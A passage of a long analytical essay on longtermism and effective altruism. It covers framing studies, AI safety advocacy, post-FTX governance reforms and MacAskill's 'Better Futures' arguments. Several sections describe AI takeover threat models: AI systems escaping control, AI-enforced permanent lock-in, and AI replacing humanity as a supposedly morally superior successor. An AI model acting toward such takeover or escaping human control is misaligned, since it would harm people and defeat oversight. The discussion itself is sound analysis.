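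That openness can hide disagreements between donors. Longtermists and donors who care only about people alive today could give to the same catastrophic-risk fund without realising that they disagree about how it should spend the money. If the fund spent it on refuges, for instance, longtermists would have reason to be pleased, but the other donors would not.

### How people respond to the words

When organisations changed their names in 2023, nobody had directly tested whether this would help, according to David Moss of Rethink Priorities. He added in the discussion with Barnes that such tests often produce surprising results. His organisation later ran three pilot studies, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The last took place after Britain's 2024 election, so its results can't have informed the 2023 name changes.

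In its first study, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 American adults either a mild or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. People generally preferred the mild versions, but the margin varied widely between causes. The wording made no apparent difference for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities suspects that Covid-19 had made such language seem less alarmist.

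The second study divided about 2,100 Americans into three groups to separate reactions to names from reactions to ideas. One group saw only terms such as "longtermism" and "existential risk reduction", another saw only descriptions, and the third saw both. In all three groups, longtermism did badly and global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well. People also chose longtermism most often as the item they liked least.

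The word's bad reputation can't fully explain this, because the group that saw only descriptions never saw the word. The description they read was close to the weak definition that MacAskill had expected most people to find attractive. It may have suffered by comparison, since the descriptions of catastrophic risk named pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, while the description of longtermism named only a future "hundreds or thousands of years away".

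In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated names and descriptions together on a scale from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). The researchers gave some of the averages in the discussion under *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*.

| Item | Average rating | Chance that a person prefers AI safety to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
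| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism came last, but its average was still above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards liking it. They liked it much less than the work that longtermists fund. It also came last when people chose which topic they would most like to learn about.

Rethink Priorities warned against relying heavily on these pilots, which could detect only fairly large differences. Everyone in the British study rated every item, which invites comparison, whereas in ordinary life a person might come across just one. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold predicted only two of six comparisons correctly. They wrongly expected people to prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety", but correctly expected them to prefer "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

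*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The paper explains that people avoid thinking about death and find little in stories of extinction that connects with their own lives. This result counts against the expectation that a threat to "you and everyone you know" would move people when talk of distant descendants had not. Replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" may make an argument easier to accept without moving most listeners to act.

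### AI safety's public case

AI safety campaigners have mostly argued from the risk of extinction and rarely mention the far future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People can agree with the statement because they want to stay alive, because they care about the next billion years, or for some reason in between.

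A month later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside set out the center's fuller case in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They divided the dangers into malicious use, competition between developers or countries, accidents within organisations, and AI systems that escape control. None of these categories depends on how many people might live in the future.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superintelligence on the grounds that it would kill everyone. People who think the risk is only moderate may need a different reason to stop its development. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The requirement for public support applies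 however small the risk is.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, focused on practical means when he testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He argued that the AI race couldn't continue at its present pace if nobody could obtain the huge stocks of chips and the energy that new data centres need, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told TIME (*Dan Hendrycks*) that an international AI arms race would have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill "all or most of humanity". For a strong longtermist, the difference between "all" and "most" could matter more than anything else, but Hendrycks treats them alike in his warning, as most listeners would.

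### AI safety advocates against utilitarianism

Hendrycks had left longtermism out of his case, but in September 2026 he attacked the reasoning behind it in an essay in AI Frontiers. The essay starts from the principle that well-being counts equally no matter who has it. If machines could turn a given amount of electricity into far more pleasure than people can, a total utilitarian should give the electricity to the machines. The same reasoning applies to every other resource, so people would end up with nothing.

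Philosophers have long used an imaginary "utility monster" of this kind as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks points out that Carl Shulman and Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" and considered a compromise in which such machines would get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. (A ten-thousandth of the resources of the cosmos would be far more than humanity has now, but Hendrycks's concern is what utilitarians would do if no compromise were available.)

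He also criticises the vocabulary. Researchers at Bostrom's now-closed institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If AI systems killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy machines, that would be a complete disaster for humans but hardly an existential catastrophe in the first sense. It would clearly be a global catastrophe. This is the case that worries Hendrycks most, and whether it counts as a catastrophe can depend on whether the term used is "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

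Hendrycks fears that a practical conflict could arise over who stays in charge. If the public voted to keep humans in control of AI, some utilitarians might regard this as "lock-in" of inferior values and release an AI system they trusted more, accepting some risk of extinction. Seeing the vote as lock-in might look reasonable to a longtermist who shares MacAskill's worry that much of the future's value could be lost under human control, but it doesn't follow that they should defy the vote.

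There is little evidence that people at AI companies would take that second step. Hendrycks lists friendships, marriages and past ties to effective altruism, but concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. He also cites a single researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals accept being replaced by AI because it would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive. Public examples of the second attitude are easier to find. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist".

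Hendrycks's remedy is for the government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" once AI development is more automated. The problem is that this would mean judging people by their moral philosophy rather than by anything they had done.

Effective altruists disagreed about the essay. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one of them called it well informed and said the movement needed an answer to it. A commenter on the same post objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners would have disliked impartiality's conclusions too. Another commenter attacked his alternative, Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely you are connected to them, and asked whether sexism or racism is right if people feel closer to their own sex or race.

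The first objection has force against Hendrycks's argument in general, but it leaves open what a utilitarian would do if people and happier machines couldn't both survive. Longtermists can answer more easily by valuing humanity's survival for its own sake, as many do. They can then reject replacing people with machines without giving up their concern for the far future. Outsiders can't tell from the name "Global Catastrophic Risks" whether a team's members hold that view.

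In the same magazine in November, Williams wanted "humanists" to replace effective altruists as leaders of the opposition to the AI industry. Krueger had also complained to the Canadian committee about people in the industry who welcome humanity's replacement as the next step in evolution. All three critics think AI could be catastrophic, so the old reply that critics of longtermism don't take AI seriously doesn't apply to them.

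### The label returns

By autumn 2026 outsiders were again explaining AI safety through its philosophical origins. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration saw this as a distraction from growing public concern. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) traced the quarrel in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* to a Department of Defense post that proclaimed "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Puel (2026) noted in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* that *The Economist* devoted a special issue to the movement in October, and that the name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, recalls longtermism.

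Most of these attacks name effective altruism rather than longtermism, so dropping the narrower word may have spared organisations some trouble. But it didn't hide the connection from anyone who looked into people's careers or funding. A Talking Points Memo writer went back to MacAskill's coining of "longtermism" in 2017 to explain why so many people in AI safety worry about extinction. He said their links to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism gave him "a lot of pause" about their warnings, but added that the absurdity of those ideas wouldn't show that AI was safe.

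## Reforms in effective altruist organisations after 2022

A new label couldn't address complaints about who ran effective altruist organisations and how well they did it. Those complaints grew much louder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major longtermist donor. Critics wanted to know who had vetted the money and who could have objected, which are separate questions from whether longtermist arguments are sound. Beckstead and MacAskill were both trustees of Effective Ventures, which received FTX money, while Beckstead also ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

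Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that housed about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The projects' budgets totalled more than $100 million, but neither charity had a chief executive. Zachary Robinson took over the American one in January 2023 and later published an account of its problems. Robinson (2024) admits in *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"* that some projects spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had only promised them.

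### What critics asked for

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had already criticised how effective altruists study existential risk, gave funders a list of reforms before FTX collapsed. In *EA Structural Reforms* she asked for legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, public lists of each institution's funders, and detailed reports of conflicts of interest in grant-making. She wanted every institution to halve its reliance on effective altruist funders within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good.

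Cremer also wanted effective altruists to make funding decisions collectively within five years. They would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area and test different ways of deliberating and voting. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members would review the decisions of one existing grant committee. She was less sure about some bolder ideas, such as giving journalists full access and setting up a foundation to investigate the movement, and proposed studying them first.

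In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published a critique of more than 20,000 words that borrowed heavily from Cremer's list. They wanted members to be able to elect and recall leaders, and the largest funders to split up within three years. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing jobs and grants, and they recalled that someone had used a pseudonym for the same reason when entering a 2022 criticism contest. That entry, which won no prize, had warned about taking money from crypto billionaires such as Bankman-Fried.

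Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, wanted outsiders to investigate the movement's dealings with FTX and publish what they found. The forum post *We need an independent investigation* quotes her as saying that leaders had made "extensive and significant mistakes" and hadn't addressed them.

| Demand | What the organisations did |
|---|---|
| Separate boards | Effective Ventures replaced every board member and began to break up |
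| Rules on conflicts of interest | Written declarations, with reminders at every vote |
| A public investigation | A private one, with a short statement of the result |
| Protection for dissent | Easier whistleblowing for staff, but months of limits on public comment |
| Democratic control | Refused |
| Less reliance on a few donors | Background checks on donors, but little change in who pays |

### New boards and a regulator's report

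Some Effective Ventures board members left because they had to sit out every decision about FTX and so could contribute little. Others left because they were exhausted or disagreed with the movement's leaders. Effective Ventures then looked for replacements with more operational experience, having previously favoured backgrounds such as philosophy. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest, and project heads could object to a candidate.

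In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become independent organisations with their own boards, a change it expected to take one or two years. The main advantage is that a lawsuit against one project no longer threatens the others. Some people suspected that the charity regulator had pushed for the split, but Rob Gledhill of Effective Ventures said it hadn't.

One reader of the announcement proposed going further and barring anyone from holding a senior position in more than one effective altruist organisation, which would prevent a repeat of Beckstead's and MacAskill's double roles. But under that rule, a dozen organisations with five board members each would need sixty different people, and Robinson, whose two boards had only seven members between them, reported that good candidates were very hard to find. He was running both the American charity and the Centre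 for Effective Altruism, which he admitted wasn't ideal.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022. Its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), concluded that after FTX collapsed the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money. It also found problems in the years before. Two trustees held positions at FTX's charitable bodies, which made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time. The charity gave trustees no training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022, a month before the collapse, new trustees didn't have to disclose them. As income grew, staff didn't follow the charity's financial policies.

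The Charity Commission found no evidence that any conflict of interest over FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted its conclusion that the charity had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". By "these things", the Commission meant weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

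The report supports critics who said that Effective Ventures had been poorly run, but not those who suspected its trustees of corruption. It doesn't settle whether leaders of the movement should have trusted Bankman-Fried, because the inquiry looked only at one charity's assets and management.

The new rules on conflicts are stricter. Board members fill in forms about their investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards now ask about conflicts at each vote instead of assuming that silence means there are none. Robinson even worries that members now withdraw from decisions too often. Cremer, however, had asked for detailed reporting in grant-making across the movement, and the public can't learn from a declaration to the board of Effective Ventures why a separate foundation funded a friend of one of the foundation's staff.

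### A private investigation

Effective Ventures paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. About $4.2 million came from the British charity. According to a commenter on the announcement, the two charities kept what FTX had given them in 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total.

Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation and had once worked for the prosecutors' office that convicted Bankman-Fried, publicly confirmed this finding. He added that witnesses at the trial had testified that only four people knew, all at FTX or its sister trading firm.

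That finding is good evidence about the fraud, but Kagan's complaint was that leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, which they could have done without knowing about the fraud. Effective Ventures published only the finding about the fraud, saying that releasing more would expose people who had spoken in confidence and would give up legal protections.

Robinson also declined to pay for a public investigation. He argued that people with private information would talk only if the investigator promised to keep the details vague, and a vague report wouldn't restore trust. He thought insiders wouldn't look independent, while outsiders would struggle to understand the community or meet its "unusually high" standards of evidence. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

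The point about confidential witnesses is serious, though public inquiries in other fields face the same problem and still publish useful findings. His doubt about outsiders is weaker, because critics had complained that effective altruists think too highly of their own judgement, and he was using that high opinion as a reason not to let anyone else judge them. Some people inside the movement also disagreed with him. In *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, Wise, Gooen and Donald (2023) listed a comprehensive investigation among the projects they wanted to see, and said that as far as they knew nobody was doing one.

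### Room for dissent

Effective Ventures made its whistleblowing policy easier to find and use. Staff can now write anonymously to the boards, or choose either a man or a woman as their first contact. The contacts vary in how involved they are with effective altruism. The policy doesn't guarantee complete confidentiality, because an investigation may make that impossible.

This helps an employee who sees something wrong at work, but does little for a researcher elsewhere who wants to criticise the foundation that pays her salary. The anonymous authors had such researchers in mind, among others, and wanted funders to support severe critics "enthusiastically". A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* replied that no movement would do that for people who call it morally corrupt, as Crary had. That's a fair point about enthusiasm, but a funder could promise not to punish criticism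 even if it doesn't fund it.

For months after FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures also restricted what its own staff and board could say. At first it required central approval for every public statement about FTX, but in February 2023 it narrowed the rule to cover mainly its own relationship with FTX and its legal structure. MacAskill has written that he tried many times to post something, and Robinson confirms that the charity's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it. The lawyers feared that opponents in court would use any careless statement, and because all the projects shared a legal entity, one person's statement could have cost all of them money.

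Robinson still isn't sure that the policy of silence was a mistake, because it may have prevented lawsuits. But he thinks it "seriously worsened" the community's attempts to understand what had happened and contributed to a loss of trust in prominent figures. The silence was especially damaging to longtermists because MacAskill, their best-known advocate, said very little publicly about how he had misjudged Bankman-Fried.

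A later case shows that a written policy may not be enough. Effective Ventures had revised its rules on harassment after an investigation into sexual misconduct by a board member. In autumn 2024 an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the human resources department a complaint that contained inappropriate material about a colleague. Staff handled it as an ordinary complaint, and the Centre began an investigation only after the colleague approached its legal team in August 2025. Robinson publicly apologised to her for "substantial mistakes" and said that she should never have had to push for action herself.

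### Who decides what to fund

Organisations resisted democratic control more than any other demand. In 2023 Julia Wise, who worked on community health at the Centre, led a project to sort through reform proposals with Ozzie Gooen, an independent researcher, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They first called it a "taskforce", but later regretted the name because it made a small project sound official. Wise interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued a year of forum posts on reform. The project took about two months of one person's time.

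Wise and colleagues found few clear improvements. Thoughtful people disagreed about whether many of the ideas would do good or harm. The three produced advice on boards, conflicts of interest in grant-making and what staff had learned at organisations with bad leaders, but nobody had to follow it. Two of them worked for organisations whose power Cremer wanted to limit, and two months is very little time to redesign how a movement spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

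Some of the delay was the reformers' own fault. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, a forum post from January 2023, complained that most suggestions were too vague to assess, and proposed raising money to develop better ones. That criticism applies to a demand such as "democratise institutions", which leaves open who would get a vote, but not to Cremer's first step, which anyone with $50,000 and a list of willing members could have tested. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* expressed surprise that people hadn't discussed her list of proposals more after FTX, though it accepted that collective funding would be harder to arrange than protection for whistleblowers.

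In August 2024, Zach Robinson explained the Centre for Effective Altruism's "principles-first" policy. The Centre would promote four principles rather than any single cause: giving more weight to actions that help more people, seeking the truth instead of defending one's own side, not favouring those close to oneself, and accepting that resources are limited. He wrote that "EA is not longtermism", and that it isn't AI safety either.

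But the Centre still has to choose speakers. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of all the content on the three main stages covered topics common to all causes. Roughly 43 per cent dealt with existential risk, 14 per cent with global health and 10 per cent with animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, although he sometimes worried that this could go too far.

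Some members wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism to divide its attention according to surveys of the community. He refused, because members haven't all thought equally hard about which causes matter most, and because the Centre exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy members. He sees the community as the Centre's "team, not its customers". *Stewardship*, the Centre's strategy from March 2025, denies that the Centre owns the movement and promises to keep asking for members' views, but it describes the Centre's commitment to principles as "doubling down on the status quo".

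It's reasonable to give more weight to people who have studied a question, but their expertise is harder to check here than in a field like surgery, because nobody has a record of improving the world thousands of years from now. Robinson also recognised that the experts' agreement may be partly circular. Organisers can cite a survey of people at a leaders' meeting to justify more focus on existential risk, then invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, where a survey will show even stronger support. Cremer's random samples would break this circle because the organisers wouldn't choose who took part.

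### Where the money comes from

Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. It keeps a list of people whose money it won't accept, and at least one project has decided not to approach a donor as a result. Robinson doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX, because the database they rely on mostly records offences that courts or journalists have already uncovered.

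The checks also don't reduce dependence on a single honest donor. When FTX collapsed, longtermist organisations lost one of their two largest sources of money and became more reliant on the other, Open Philanthropy. In 2024 most of the Centre's funding came from Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team. Robinson wanted a wider range of donors, but said it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. Wise and colleagues had also concluded that a wider range of funders would clearly be beneficial but hard to achieve.

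In November 2026 the journalist Jacob Davis turned this into a general accusation in the Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development. Davis argues that the AI money supports a "self-selecting" community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

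These totals show what the grants were for, but not who received them. A grant for AI safety may go to a university laboratory with no ties to effective altruism. To prove the accusation, Davis would need to sort the recipients by their ties to the movement. The accusation is clearly true of the Centre, whose job is to build the movement and which is funded by the movement's main funder. Davis also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected cause when investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. But investors are mostly paying for products they expect people to buy, and safety research can still be short of money.

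Defenders had already answered similar attacks that autumn. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) pointed out that donors had directed $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained that people judge the movement by its "loudest minority" and said that many members don't believe AI will kill everyone.

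Singer's figure disproves any claim that effective altruists fund only themselves. It doesn't answer Davis, who accepts that malaria nets are a good use of money but objects to the share that goes elsewhere. Olvera may be right about how many members hold each view, but Davis's objection is about spending, and most of the largest funder's money goes to work on long-term and existential risk.

Anthropic's employees and early investors may soon give away billions, as Torres expects. This would reduce the movement's dependence on one foundation without necessarily making its income safer. Suppose a foundation gives $500 million a year and twenty Anthropic shareholders give $50 million each. The movement would have twenty-one large donors, but if the share price halved and the shareholders halved their gifts, it would lose a third of its income. A reader of Robinson's account raised this concern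 about Anthropic, and noted that even an honest FTX might have cut its donations sharply when cryptocurrencies crashed in 2022.

These gifts also would not achieve what Cremer wanted. She hoped organisations would have to persuade people outside the movement, but many of the new donors would already be sympathetic to it. Williams thinks the ties to AI companies are too close, and the gifts would strengthen them.

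In 2026 the fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. Robinson, the head of the Centre, objected that she hadn't yet earned back people's trust, and said the Centre would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events. He could do little more, because "nobody runs EA". Breaking up Effective Ventures had protected each organisation from the others' mistakes, but nobody in a decentralised movement can make an independent organisation meet a common standard. Robinson also said that public and community trust had taken years "to even partially rebuild", and he had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

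### Better-run organisations and the same arithmetic

Better governance does not answer the objections to longtermist reasoning. The staff of a foundation with an elected board, published accounts and a hundred unrelated donors could still multiply a quadrillion future people by a tiny probability and send every dollar to AI safety. The objections would apply to that foundation, but not to a badly run charity that spent everything on malaria nets.

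Governance is more relevant to the fear that longtermists will excuse harmful means. Auditors and independent trustees make fraud harder to commit, whether the motive is to help future generations or personal gain. They protect other people from someone who reasons badly, but they don't show what is wrong with the reasoning.

Cremer wanted effective altruism to become a "testing ground" for better ways of making decisions, according to the forum discussion that Griffes (2023) started under the title *How effective altruists ignored risk*. People can share that goal whatever they think about the far future, and Cremer didn't present her reforms as a refutation of longtermism. A commenter in the discussion noted that she didn't consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main driver of Bankman-Fried's behaviour.

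The complaint about rule by a small elite is the one that governance reform could answer directly. Organisations mostly adopted reforms that any charity of their size should already have had, such as a finance team and a conflicts policy. They rejected reforms that would have let other people change their priorities. A panel of randomly chosen members, for example, might or might not have moved money from AI safety to malaria nets, but a few funders and their advisers would no longer have made that decision alone.

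Even letting a foundation's supporters vote on its grants would have been a limited kind of democracy. By Singer's count, there are tens of thousands of effective altruists, and they are far richer and better educated than most of the people whose future they discuss. A Kenyan farmer would still have no say in whether a Californian foundation funds bed nets or AI research.

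## Defenders who keep the far future at the centre

A well-governed foundation could still rank its grants by their effects on the far future, and some philosophers think it should. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill published "The Case for Strong Longtermism" in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, two years after Open Philanthropy and others had dropped the word "longtermism". In August 2025 MacAskill released a series of essays whose argument depends on the far future even more than the case for preventing extinction does.

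### The strong claim in 2025

In the book, Greaves and MacAskill still defend both the axiological claim, about what is best, and the deontic one, about what we ought to do. For an exact version of the first, we can go back to their 2021 working paper. Greaves and MacAskill say there that two conditions hold in the most important decisions people face today:

- Every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future.
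- Every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The second condition rules out cases where the first holds only by coincidence. Suppose malaria nets did 100 units of good this century and one unit later, and no alternative did more than 50 units this century or one later. Nets would be the best option overall, and nothing would be better for the far future, so the first condition would hold. But this would hardly vindicate longtermism, since nearly all the good would happen this century.

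They also reply to people who doubt that any current project can help the far future. A government that sees nothing worth funding can pay for research to find something, or set up a fund that pays out only when a good opportunity appears. Sceptics therefore have to be nearly certain that no good project exists and that nobody will ever find one. That position is hard to defend, but the argument supports only a research budget or a savings fund. It doesn't show that the AI safety grants longtermists make today are good.

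*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, restates strong longtermism in similar terms but argues that longtermists have focused too much on preventing catastrophes.

### Surviving and flourishing

The same concern appears in MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025), also published by Forethought. He separates two ways to improve the future: increasing "Surviving" or increasing "Flourishing". "Surviving" is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or a permanent AI takeover. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we survive, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach. In *The basic case for better futures*, a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) multiply the two to estimate the expected value of the future.

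MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of surviving and a future that achieves 10 per cent of its potential, figures he says are close to his own views:

As things stand: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible future

Survival guaranteed: 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 points

Flourishing perfected: 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points

Perfecting the future would therefore do 36 times as much good as guaranteeing our survival this century. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as that guarantee.

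The ratio is very sensitive to both inputs. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving and a future that achieves 1 per cent of its potential, the ratio is 9,801. But if both figures were 80 per cent, the two gains would be equal.

The figure of 36 also compares two complete solutions, which nobody can buy. Suppose $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of the danger to survival, for a gain of 0.02 points. To match that gain, the same money spent on flourishing would have to close 1/3,600 of the gap between the future we expect and the best one. That fraction is small, but somebody still has to show that money can close it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark".

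He takes a further argument from Trammell, who points out that a world that needs saving is probably a badly run one. For example, suppose half of all possible worlds are careful, run no risk this century and achieve 15 per cent of their potential. The other half are reckless, run a 40 per cent risk and achieve 3 per cent if they survive. The overall risk is then 20 per cent and the surviving worlds average about 10 per cent, much as in MacAskill's illustration. But every world we save is a reckless one, so removing all the risk gains only 0.6 percentage points, instead of the 2 we would get by multiplying those two averages.

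### Why a surviving future might disappoint

The essays describe an imagined society like ours, but without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want. MacAskill thinks the step from today's world to that "common-sense utopia" might be very small compared with the step from there to the best future we could achieve.

In the second essay, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. You may get there because the island is large and close, or because the crew navigates well. They argue that the island is small, partly because they treat the future's value as a product of several factors. If there were ten of these, such as how society treats animals and how it shares out power, a civilisation that scored 90 per cent on every one would achieve only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the best possible value.

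Even if very few possible futures are close to the best one, civilisation could still steer towards one of them. Nick Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The paper also considers the argument that very rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on their moral goals. But those goals may be mistaken, and they could, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a favoured god.

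Someone could also say that a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would already be close to the best possible outcome. *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that common sense supports this, but finds a problem with any view that sets a low limit on how good an outcome can be and no limit on how bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If filling one with happy people is nearly as good as filling them all, while misery keeps getting worse as it spreads, then even a minuscule chance that someone will fill them all with misery makes human survival bad in expectation. That conclusion is awkward for the view, though its defenders could avoid it by also limiting how much extra misery counts.

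MacAskill also weakens his estimate of 10 per cent by saying we should assume that we have "almost no idea" what the best futures would look like, which makes it hard to say how far short of them we are likely to fall. His best defence is that you can be fairly sure of missing a small target in the dark without knowing where it is. That makes a shortfall believable, but it doesn't justify expecting 10 per cent rather than 60.

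Because William MacAskill doesn't know what the best future is, he doesn't want to aim at a particular utopia. He proposes that society first reach "viatopia", a state from which it could guide itself towards a near-best outcome. In that state, existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions carefully. This partly answers the complaint that a small elite wants to impose its plans on everybody, although someone still has to decide when society has reached viatopia.

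### What the interests of living people leave out

MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Those people have an obvious interest in not dying, but hardly any personal stake in whether civilisation in the year 100,000 reaches 10 or 50 per cent of its potential.

Suppose governments had to choose between two treaties on settling other star systems. Everyone alive today would be equally safe and prosperous under either. One would give every distant system permanently to a single regime, while the other would divide them among many cultures. If we count only the interests of living people, the treaties are equally good. We could also count what living people want for the distant future, but this supports the second treaty only as far as they already care about that future.

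The defenders' main worry about softer arguments is that they give too little weight to lock-in, entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian leader who is the first to build superintelligence. An AI police force could prevent rebellions, an AI army could prevent coups, and before dying the leader could hand power to an AI successor with the same goals.

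*Beyond Existential Risk* explains how such a system might last. Software can make exact copies of itself, keep backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals haven't changed. A distant star system might also be so hard to attack that whoever settled it first would keep it. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Nobody has tested any of this, but a dictator could start with a temporary regime. Ten years in power could be enough to secure another twenty, and AI might make the regime permanent within that time.

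The paper also describes a case in which preventing extinction would be a mistake. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5 per cent worse at all future times:

No world government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

World government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Bostrom's Maxipok rule recommends the government because the rule is based only on the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A team whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks might recommend it too. The numbers are invented, and the government would be the better choice if the risk were above 5 per cent. The example still shows that someone has to compare the two effects, which requires some view about the value of later centuries.

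Digital minds raise the same difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates by Toby Newberry that a civilisation that stayed on Earth might contain 10¹⁴ future lives without conscious machines and 10¹⁸ with them. In the second case, digital beings would outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, and their legal rights could matter more than anything that happened to people. Someone who cares only about those now alive has little reason to study those rights until such beings exist.

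The defenders also worry about s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. These could occur even if everyone survived, so efforts to prevent extinction could miss them. MacAskill thinks s-risks might be the top priority on some values. He tentatively gives suffering four to ten times the weight of happiness, but still suspects that improving good futures should usually come first. His reasons are that suffering seems less likely to be created on that scale and that specialists have struggled to find ways to prevent it.

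Honesty is another reason to keep the far future in the public argument. A foundation that funds research on the rights of digital minds out of concern for the next million years would mislead people if it explained the grant by citing pandemics. This reason doesn't apply to people in AI safety who were never longtermists.

### A debate about extinction

In March 2025, five months before MacAskill's essays came out, the Effective Altruism Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Users debated whether additional work would do more good by reducing "the chance of our extinction" or by increasing "the value of futures where we survive", and placed their avatars on a line between strong disagreement and strong agreement. MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen were among those who took questions in a live discussion.

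The organisers published the final vote as an image, without figures, in a round-up called *Best of*. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because "our extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. Most AI safety work therefore counted as improving the future, and someone whose greatest fear was that AI would kill everyone could consistently vote against prioritising extinction prevention. MacAskill's essays instead treat AI takeover as a failure to survive, so the vote doesn't show how many users agreed with them.

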